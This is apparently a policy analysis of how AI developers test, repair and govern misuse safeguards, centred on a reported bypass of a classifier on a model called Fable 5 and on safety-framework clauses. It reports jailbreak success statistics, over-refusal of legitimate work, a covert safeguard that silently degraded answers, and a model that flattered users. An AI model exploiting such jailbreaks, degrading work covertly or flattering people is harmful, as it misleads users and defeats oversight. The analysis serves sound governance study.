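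A low failure rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, an attacker with 20 prompts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. OpenAI ran a separate test that a model passes only if it withstands every attempt, and reports that Astra improved on earlier models in that test too. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development. OpenAI then introduced measures against them.

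### Differences between companies

Some developers could improve their safeguards by adopting what their competitors already do. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests in which the non-profit FAR.AI found that two leading models were cheap to break. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of widely available jailbreak techniques on four models, with 1,000 drawn at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area.

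| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

When 1,000 random draws produce no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, some 300,000 of the more than 100 million combinations available to the testers would work. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which are often more powerful. That helps explain how UK AISI could break GPT-5.6 Sol when FAR.AI's testers could not. By July, Fable 5 already had its new classifier, so its result does not describe the version that went offline in June.

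The comparison between companies is more reliable, because all four models faced the same attacks. Timm and colleagues attribute Anthropic's and OpenAI's stronger results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, and say other developers could avoid many of the failures by using publicly described methods. A government could therefore reasonably tell a developer whose model has dozens of cheap universal jailbreaks to fix them. Fable 5 was already among the best-defended models, so Anthropic had no comparable ready-made improvements to adopt.

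Repairs can also be uneven. Ten of FAR.AI's expert-chosen attacks were universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, and Grok 4.5 resisted all ten. But in each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### What the repair of Fable 5 achieved

Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too general to help an attacker. If both claims are true, the company did what Sacks had asked for.

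The figure applies to one technique. Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise the behaviour that technique leads to, so a high score is expected. A different technique that leads to the same behaviour might be blocked less often, and one that leads to another forbidden behaviour might not be blocked at all. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many cases there were or how much the testers varied their wording. A better measure would come from testers who had not seen the classifier's training examples and tried to reach the same result in new ways.

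CAISI's praise, as Anthropic reports it, covers both the old and the new safeguards, so it doesn't show how much the repair added. It does suggest that the government's own testers can call a safeguard strong even when they know of a way around it, which is hard to reconcile with a demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass.

It is also unclear how much the repair reduced the danger. The blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws. If so, the repair does little to limit what an attacker can learn about them. Its benefit depends on whether Fable 5 could use the technique to find other flaws that Opus 4.8 could not.

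### Why slightly stricter blocking affects so many people

A developer can guard against unreported techniques by making its classifier stricter overall. The trade-off depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its developer can choose between two settings. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
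|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests blocked | 90% | 99% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful requests let through | 10 | 1 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 99 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | 19,998 |
| Harmful requests as a share of everything blocked | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Each day, the stricter setting stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 9,999 more harmless ones, or about 1,100 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. The classifier wrongly blocks only 2% of harmless requests, but these requests are so much more common than harmful ones that they make up about 202 of every 203 it blocks.

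If each of the 1,100 interruptions costs a user $2 in lost time, stopping one more harmful request costs about $2,200. That is very little if the request could have led to an attack on a power grid, but it is wasted if the attacker could have got the same answer from another model a minute later. How strict a classifier should be therefore depends partly on how much uplift the model provides, which is disputed.

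A stricter setting blocks fewer harmless requests for each extra harmful one when the developer applies it to riskier traffic. If one request in 100 were harmful instead of one in 10,000, the same change of setting would block only 11 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one. OpenAI takes this approach with Astra, making the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk and keeping the standard limits for everyone else. However, security professionals may look like high-risk users because they routinely ask about attacks.

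A test by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. OpenAI reports that the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Better training can improve both results at once. In its tests on other sensitive subjects, OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refused fewer harmless ones.

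### What stricter safeguards cost users

Both companies admit their safeguards interrupt legitimate work. Besides the extra false positives from its new classifier, Anthropic says it blocks a "large fraction" of low-risk dual-use requests. OpenAI warned before Astra's launch that its checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no obvious connection to security. It expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Astra's API customers can be affected more than ChatGPT users. If the monitor for unauthorised actions flags an API customer's task, the task stops, whereas a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue.

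Defenders also lose work that the companies block on purpose. OpenAI's tests give an idea of how much, because the company compared standard access to Astra with Daybreak Blue, its version for vetted defenders:

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Cyber red-teaming (authorised simulated attacks) | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

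A defender with standard access therefore gets almost no help in proving that a flaw is real, although the model is clearly able to do it. OpenAI can argue that this is how trusted access should work, since people it has checked can use this ability. But for defenders who have not applied, do not qualify or are still waiting, these refusals have much the same effect as false positives, even though the safeguard is working as designed.

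The drawback of monitoring is reduced privacy. Anthropic decided to keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, overriding earlier contracts in which it had promised to keep none, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic said it needed the data to refine its classifiers and would not train models on it. Customers who had chosen the company partly for its promise of zero retention still had to accept the new terms or go without the model.

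With Fable 5.1, Anthropic later announced a system under which business customers will keep the data in cloud storage they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. For those customers, Anthropic has given up, at least temporarily, a form of monitoring it had called necessary in June.

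### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard meant to hinder people using it to develop competing AI models. When a request appeared to be for such work, the safeguard made the model less effective without telling the user or switching to another model. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

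After protests from AI researchers, Anthropic reversed its decision to hide a Claude safeguard in June 2026. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, the company promised to make the safeguard visible and to send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. It said hidden safeguards can be aimed more narrowly and produce very few false positives, but called choosing them "the wrong tradeoff". It expected the visible version to flag more harmless work.

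Anthropic's explanation makes sense technically. People who can see when a safeguard triggers can adjust their wording until it doesn't, so the developer has to block a wider range of requests to get the same protection. UK AISI's testers benefited from this kind of feedback when they worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

But a hidden false positive does more harm than a visible one. A researcher who can see that a request went to a weaker model can rephrase it, complain or use another product, while one who unknowingly receives a worse answer may build on it or publish a comparison that underrates the model. Users also cannot report errors they never notice, so the developer loses one of its main ways of learning how often the safeguard is wrong. Outsiders would have found it very hard to check the low false-positive rate that Anthropic estimated.

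### Loosening safeguards after release

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with strict biology safeguards and relaxed them later. At launch, they blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. On 7 August, about two months after launch, it announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests.

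Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its classifier blocks, described harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained and retested the classifier. Users can now ask about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Fable 5 still passes requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so professional researchers gained much less than patients and students.

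Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish how many such requests each version misses. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began allowing the public model to look for software vulnerabilities, while still blocking exploit generation and penetration testing. It said users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from allowing a task the company used to block, rather than from telling harmful and harmless requests apart more accurately.

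Finding vulnerabilities was also most of what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers in June. Anthropic trained a classifier to block this, then within months allowed the successor to do the same kind of work openly. Competing models may have improved so much in the meantime that the ability no longer gave attackers anything new. Or the classifier may have been stricter than the risk ever justified, as Katie Moussouris argued at the time. The experiment Zvi proposed would help decide between these explanations.

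## What safety frameworks say about a safeguard that fails after release

Anthropic decided for itself in June 2026 that the bypass of Fable 5 did not justify taking the model offline. A company can limit its discretion in such cases by promising in its safety framework what it will do if a safeguard on a released model proves weaker than claimed. Few companies have made that promise in usable terms, because their frameworks focus on the decision to release. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once included a promise to withdraw a model that lacked the required safeguards. But the promise did not cover cyberattacks, and Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, less than four months before the dispute.

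### The 2023 promise to fix jailbreaks

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of the policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model belonged in ASL-3 if, for example, access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A catastrophe meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

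Anthropic's policy became known for its promise to stop training more capable models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever the company's safety measures fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The promise concerned models not yet trained or released, so it gave little guidance on a model that customers were already using.

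A lesser-known clause did cover released models. If Anthropic learned of a weakness that enabled catastrophic harm, such as a jailbreak, it would fix the weakness "promptly", for example within half the time in which such harm could realistically occur. By that standard, Fable 5's 18-day repair would be fast enough only if attackers needed at least 36 days to cause catastrophic harm.

This yardstick bases the deadline on the danger and not on how hard the repair is, which is the right priority for potential victims. It is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance how long an attacker will take. Still, it would have given Anthropic and the government a specific number to argue about.

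Anthropic also promised to prepare to restrict access in an extreme emergency that it could not otherwise mitigate. It planned a milder response to a related problem, a released model that proved more capable than tests had shown. It would stop supplying new customers, check existing uses for serious risks and add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. It expected that most such cases would not require full withdrawal. Closing a model to new customers is less useful against a jailbreak, since an attacker may already have an account.

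In the 2023 text, Anthropic also measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems. It explained that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one, and that counting rivals' models could start a race to the bottom. In June 2026, however, Anthropic defended Fable 5 mainly by arguing that rivals' models could do what the bypassed model had done. This defence is in tension with the 2023 rule but does not strictly contradict it, because the rule concerned catastrophes and Anthropic regarded the June bypass as minor. If the bypass had been catastrophic, a company that still followed the rule could not have relied on the comparison with rivals.

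### The 2025 promise to withdraw

By May 2025, when version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had replaced the earlier standard with a fuller procedure. Before releasing an ASL-3 model to the public, the company had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help from the model consistently, and that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to keep the system as a whole from meaningfully helping anyone cause a catastrophe. It also had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk remained acceptable.

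If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, the company promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic had made the same promise in version 2.1. The procedure in version 2.2 had three stages:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Examples were blocking some answers, passing one subject to a weaker model and making automated monitoring more sensitive. Among measures that were safe enough, Anthropic would choose those that disturbed customers least.
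2. If no interim measure was adequate, the company would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one.
3. The model could return once it met the ASL-3 standard for deployment.

Anthropic expected to reach the second stage rarely. It also promised to rehearse its response to severe jailbreaks, including restricting access in emergencies.

Anthropic wrote this procedure mainly for a model that turns out to need safeguards the company has not finished building. It plausibly also covers a safeguard that fails after release, since the model then lacks protection it needs. However, Anthropic would have decided whether a particular jailbreak meant the standard was no longer met. The standard allowed some jailbreaks, because it required only that attackers could not *consistently* obtain dangerous help.

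A footnote to the procedure also allowed an exception. If another developer reached the same dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that its model would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

Even without the exception, the procedure would not have settled the Fable 5 dispute, because version 2.2 had no cybersecurity requirement that a bypass could violate. It set thresholds and required safeguards for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. It listed cyber operations separately, as an ability that needed "ongoing assessment", because Anthropic had not yet worked out which safeguards that ability required.

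If the bypass had instead given real help with biological weapons, Anthropic would have had to restore protection promptly, perhaps by sending every biology request to a weaker model, or take the model offline. An administration official could then have cited that promise without having to invent a standard during a phone call.

### Version 3 and the move to reporting

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety framework on 24 February 2026, saying the update would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The framework now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company removed its promise to withdraw a model that lacks its required safeguards. The central new element is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic publicly describes the dangers of its models, the safeguards on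 them and how well those safeguards work.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each must contain a risk-benefit determination, in which Anthropic explains whether, and if so why, the benefits of its models justify the risks that remain after its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and make the final decision on releases. They then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

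The closest thing to a rule about weakened safeguards in Anthropic's policy covers safeguards described in a Risk Report. Anthropic must either keep such a safeguard as described or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The company can therefore weaken a safeguard without breaking the policy if it reports the change and tries hard to prevent a significant increase in risk.

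Anthropic may disclose such changes months after making them. It generally reports them in its next Risk Report, and a report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If the company changes a safeguard the day after that cut-off and publishes its next report six months after the first, the public may wait about seven months to learn of the change. The wait can be shorter. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic published a Risk Report in August 2026, about two months after the bypass of Fable 5.

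It is also doubtful that a jailbreak counts as a change. When Amazon's researchers got past the classifier, Anthropic had not changed its practice or the safeguard, and people had only learned more about how the safeguard performed. A serious jailbreak would still belong in the next report, because Anthropic must discuss how effective its safeguards are. The policy also calls for analyses between reports, but a more capable model triggers those, and a newly discovered weakness in an existing model would not.

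#### When rivals' risks justify a release

Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose. If it relies partly on that argument and judges the industry's total risk to be high, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

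The extra approval is a sensible check on a kind of reasoning that tempts companies, and that Anthropic used to defend Fable 5. But it applies to a Risk Report, which takes weeks to prepare, and not to a decision made in an afternoon to keep a model online after someone has bypassed a safeguard. The chief executive, who had the most to lose from a withdrawal, could make that decision without the board.

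#### Freedom to pause

After readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause voluntarily, the company clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). In version 3.4, the company added that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer, even when no specific commitment requires it.

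Anthropic promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead over all competitors, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Both promises apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Before launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the underlying model did not meet that definition, so neither promise applied in June.

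The strongest remaining commitment covers chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first generation, and to maintain access controls, bug bounties and other measures, regardless of what competitors do. It also says it cannot guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, note that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep even these commitments.

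### The version in force on 12 June

Anthropic revised the policy several times in the months around the dispute.

| Version | In force from | Effect on how Anthropic handles a failed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to fix catastrophic jailbreaks promptly |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Promise to reduce the risk promptly or withdraw the model |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Promise to withdraw removed, Risk Reports introduced |
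| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Freedom to pause made explicit |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust may ask for an outside review of a Risk Report |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | No direct effect |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | No direct effect |

Version 3.3 was in force when the government's order arrived, and Anthropic had used it to assess Fable 5 before launch. That version changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules on when to publish analyses of individual models.

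Version 3.4 took effect a week after Fable 5 returned from its shutdown, but none of the five changes Anthropic lists concerns jailbreaks or withdrawal. The company redefined its threshold for automated research and introduced the 30-day gap between a report's cut-off date and its publication. It must now share the full text of each report with at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance received it. It must also disclose when it has removed material from the public version, and it may divide an outside review among several reviewers. Version 3.4 was still in force on 1 September, when Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1.

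The policy may omit this partly because Anthropic was dealing with jailbreaks separately, in its draft severity scale. The scale could supply the trigger that the policy lacks, but Anthropic has not stated in the policy what it must do at each level of the scale.

### Where Anthropic covers cyber misuse

The thresholds in version 3.4 cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not people using a model for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations in version 3.0 without explaining why. They suggest the company may have come to think such attacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

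Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets a higher bar for a catastrophe. The 2023 policy referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while version 3.0 refers to existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that shut down a hospital network for a month would fall well short of that. The omission still looks odd, given that within four months Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5 from the public largely because of what the model could do in a cyberattack.

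In the month version 3.0 appeared, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that every member company had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. For Anthropic, that framework was a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates to 19 December 2025. Anthropic wrote it to meet California's legal requirements and later also used it for the European Union's.

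Anthropic says this framework covers cyber offence as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. It includes a tiered system for evaluating each danger and a plan for responding to safety incidents. Anthropic's public summary gives no deadline for repairing a safeguard and no conditions for withdrawing a model.

The division between the two documents matters for the Fable 5 case because the voluntary policy's rules on weighing risks against benefits, and on seeking the board's approval for arguments based on rivals' models, apply to cyber misuse only if Anthropic chooses to discuss it in a Risk Report. The company's system card for Fable 5.1 reflects the same division, with cyber tests reported in a separate chapter from the evaluations under the policy.

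### The argument over version 3

Anthropic justifies dropping its unconditional promises by arguing that no single company controls the total risk from AI. If a careful developer pauses because it cannot make its next model safe enough, and its competitors carry on, they set the pace of development. The careful developer loses its ability to study the most advanced models and its influence on policy, so the pause could leave the world less safe than if it had continued. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It admits that the situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

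Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so brought expensive duties and possibly a pause. The public could therefore have received a misleading picture of the danger. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, has also argued that the highest level of protection against theft by hostile states is not currently achievable, so a promise to provide it would be empty.

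Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change. They thought the old promise had made releasing an inadequately protected model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. An actual pause would also have shown the world that a leading developer considered the danger serious. A Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies a release will not have the same effect. They also worried that companies that had copied Anthropic's earlier policy would now drop the promise too, without adopting the new reports.

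They became more positive as they studied the text. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the footnote in the old policy had made the promise to pause conditional. They think the company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, because using the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. They also value the Risk Reports for covering some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

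But Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic could have done more. If the difficulty is collective action, they say, the company should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone. It could also have made promises that would have been easy to make and did not depend on competitors, such as requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. In their view, Anthropic still largely assesses itself, because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports.

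The collective action argument is much stronger for a pause in development than for a temporary withdrawal. A company that takes one product offline for a repair can keep training its next model and selling its older ones. It loses revenue and some customers, but its rivals are unlikely to gain a lasting technical lead in two or three weeks. If the company cannot tell when the repair will be finished, withdrawal begins to resemble a pause and the argument becomes stronger. Anthropic could therefore have given up its promise to pause development and kept a promise to withdraw a released model temporarily.

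The argument about honesty does apply here. If admitting that a safeguard has failed automatically forces a company to withdraw its product, staff will be tempted to call the failure borderline. A company can reduce that temptation by letting someone else judge how serious the failure is, and by attaching milder duties, such as wider blocking, to less serious failures, so that admitting one doesn't always mean withdrawing the product.

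### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Amazon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea behind these frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Amazon. It uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so it does not reflect the February 2026 rewrite.

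Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, treats cybersecurity as one of three main areas of risk and defines two levels of dangerous ability. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs such safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

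By that logic, OpenAI should not leave a High model available once its safeguards no longer minimise the risk sufficiently. But OpenAI states this standard as a condition for release and sets no deadline for meeting it again afterwards. The standard's strictness also depends on how OpenAI interprets "sufficiently". It released GPT-5.6 Sol although the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, so it evidently does not think the standard rules out every such jailbreak. Like Anthropic's old policy, the framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges doing so.

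Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, also includes a threshold for cyberattacks. When a model reaches a threshold, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate, and a governance body must accept it before general release. After release, the company may update both the safety case and the safeguards as testers find new problems. A successful jailbreak would weaken the safety case, which gives the governance body a reason to review it again. The framework doesn't commit the company to restricting the model during that review.

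xAI's August 2025 policy comes closest to describing an emergency shutdown. If the company learns of an imminent threat of serious harm, it may revoke the accounts involved. It may also temporarily shut a system down completely if leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. This is clearer about what the company would do than version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. The threshold for acting is very high, though. Amazon's report on Fable 5 described a way past a safeguard, and nobody claimed that an attack was imminent.

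Amazon's February 2025 framework sets a threshold for offensive cyber operations. Amazon promises not to deploy a model it develops that crosses this threshold until adequate safeguards are in place. Fable 5 was Anthropic's model, which Amazon sold through its cloud, so the framework did not require Amazon to stop distributing it, even though Amazon's researchers had found the bypass. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon depended entirely on Anthropic's policy.

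### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

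The gap between 35% and 52% suggests that even the leading company could improve considerably by copying its competitors. The remaining 48% would require practices that none of the twelve had fully adopted. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would accept or to specify the level of ability at which they would stop development. A company that has not stated its risk limit cannot easily show that a jailbreak has taken it past that limit.

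The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company could score well and then ignore its policy. They also combine many topics, so a high total doesn't show that a company has a sound plan for a failed safeguard. The study came out before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so it assessed an earlier version that still contained the promise to withdraw.

METR (2025) offers a template safety framework, written for an imaginary developer, that any company may copy. The template is based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR cautions that it does not necessarily consider the text ideal.

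### What a usable clause needs

The June dispute shows what a company would have to settle in advance for its framework to be of use when a safeguard fails. A usable clause needs six elements:

- **A trigger.** The company has to know which events oblige it to act. "A serious jailbreak" is too vague, since Anthropic and the officials disagreed about exactly that. A level on an agreed severity scale would be better, especially if someone outside the company assigns it.
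- **A deadline.** Anthropic's reported 90 minutes was too short for anything except withdrawal, while "promptly" can mean almost anything. A company can also set separate deadlines for limiting the danger and for completing the repair.
- **A named decider.** Someone must have the authority to act at once, and a deputy must be available if that person is not. In June the two sides disagreed even about whether officials could reach Anthropic's chief executive.
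- **An interim measure.** The company needs something to do between the report and the repair, such as wider blocking or sending a whole subject to a weaker model. Otherwise it can only choose between leaving the model as it is and withdrawing it.
- **A standard of proof.** The clause should say how strong the evidence must be and what happens while it is unclear. If the company must prove that its safeguard works, doubt leads to restrictions. If others must prove that it has failed, doubt leaves the model online.
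- **A test for restoring access.** Customers need to know when the model will return. In June, officials gave conflicting answers.

An exact deadline also lets outsiders and employees see when a company misses it. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its policy. That delay would hardly have broken a promise to test "regularly". But a voluntary deadline is weak because the company can change it. Anthropic then extended the limit to six months on the grounds that rushed tests are worse, which may well be right.

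The table checks three versions of Anthropic's policy for these elements. The last row shows whether the relevant rules cover cyberattacks, because even a complete clause would not have helped in June unless they did.

| Element | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new weakness that enables catastrophic harm | A model lacks the safeguards it requires | None for a failed safeguard |
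| Deadline | "Promptly", for example half the time an attacker needs | "Promptly" | None, though the next Risk Report should discuss the failure |
| Named decider | None for this step | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and trust in some cases, but only for Risk Reports |
| Interim measure | Restricting access in an extreme emergency | Blocking, a weaker model or closer monitoring, and withdrawal if these fail | None required, pause optional |
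| Standard of proof | None | The company must show that its safeguards meet the standard | The company must explain whether benefits justify the risks |
| Test for restoring access | None | The model meets the deployment standard | None |
| Covers cyberattacks | Yes | Under assessment only | No |

Version 2.2 comes closest to a complete clause, but it lacks a firm deadline and lets Anthropic alone judge whether the trigger has occurred. Its best feature was that it required Anthropic to restrict a model if the company could not show that the safeguards were adequate. David Sacks asked for much the same thing in June. He could have held Anthropic to its own policy if the company had extended that rule to cyberattacks and kept it.

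Among the other companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say who approves safeguards and what those safeguards must achieve, and the same standards could be used to decide when to restore access. Neither sets a deadline or requires an interim measure when a safeguard fails after release. xAI's plan includes a trigger and an emergency measure, but the trigger comes so late that a disputed jailbreak would rarely meet it. Amazon firmly rules out releasing an inadequately protected model but doesn't say what happens if the protection fails later.

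A complete clause can be short. For example, using invented figures, a company might promise that when an independent grader rates a jailbreak "high" or above, a named officer will block the affected subject within 24 hours. If testers can still reproduce the jailbreak after 72 hours, the officer will withdraw the model. The company will restore access when testers who have not seen the details of the repair fail to get past it in 100 hours. If the grader needs more time, the company will block the subject in the meantime.

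This clause would have required Anthropic to block vulnerability finding on Fable 5 more widely on the first day, while a grader studied Amazon's report. If the grader had agreed with Anthropic that weaker models could do the same, the rating would have been zero and the extra blocking would have ended. If the grader had found that the technique gave users abilities close to those of Mythos 5, Anthropic would have had 72 hours to contain it. Either way, most customers could have kept using the model during the first three days, though security professionals would have lost some legitimate help.

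## When companies have delayed, narrowed or cancelled a release

No leading developer has committed in advance to a complete procedure for a failed safeguard, so companies' past decisions are the best guide to what one will do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both postponed or given up sales of a model for safety reasons. In almost every known case, though, the public could not yet use the model.

### Two OpenAI decisions from 2025

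A company that hosts a model can reverse a release quickly, as OpenAI did within days of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The reversal caused little disruption because the older version was ready to run and customers kept a working product. OpenAI had a commercial reason to act as well as a safety reason, because a model that flatters people and encourages self-harm is a bad product.

Three months later, OpenAI delayed the release of a model with downloadable weights. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reproduces a post of 12 July in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release, which had been due the following week. It was the second postponement. Altman wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and he gave no new date. He said he was being cautious because nobody can take weights back once they are public. The Hans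 India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Aidan Clark, who led the project, as saying that the model was "phenomenal" but that "our bar for an open source model is high". OpenAI published the weights in August.

A company that sets a higher bar for releases it cannot undo may set a lower one for a hosted model, which it can withdraw. The lower bar is reasonable only if the company really will withdraw the model when something goes wrong.

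### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it only to the organisations in Project Glasswing. It based the decision on what the model could do, before any customer had misused it. The public got a comparable model about two months later, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with stronger safeguards on 9 June. Even then, Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research and labs teams, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

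Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its strongest model, though nobody outside the company knows what they would have been worth. Because of the restriction, Anthropic had to defend its choice of customers instead of a public safeguard, and officials came to suspect one customer of links to China.

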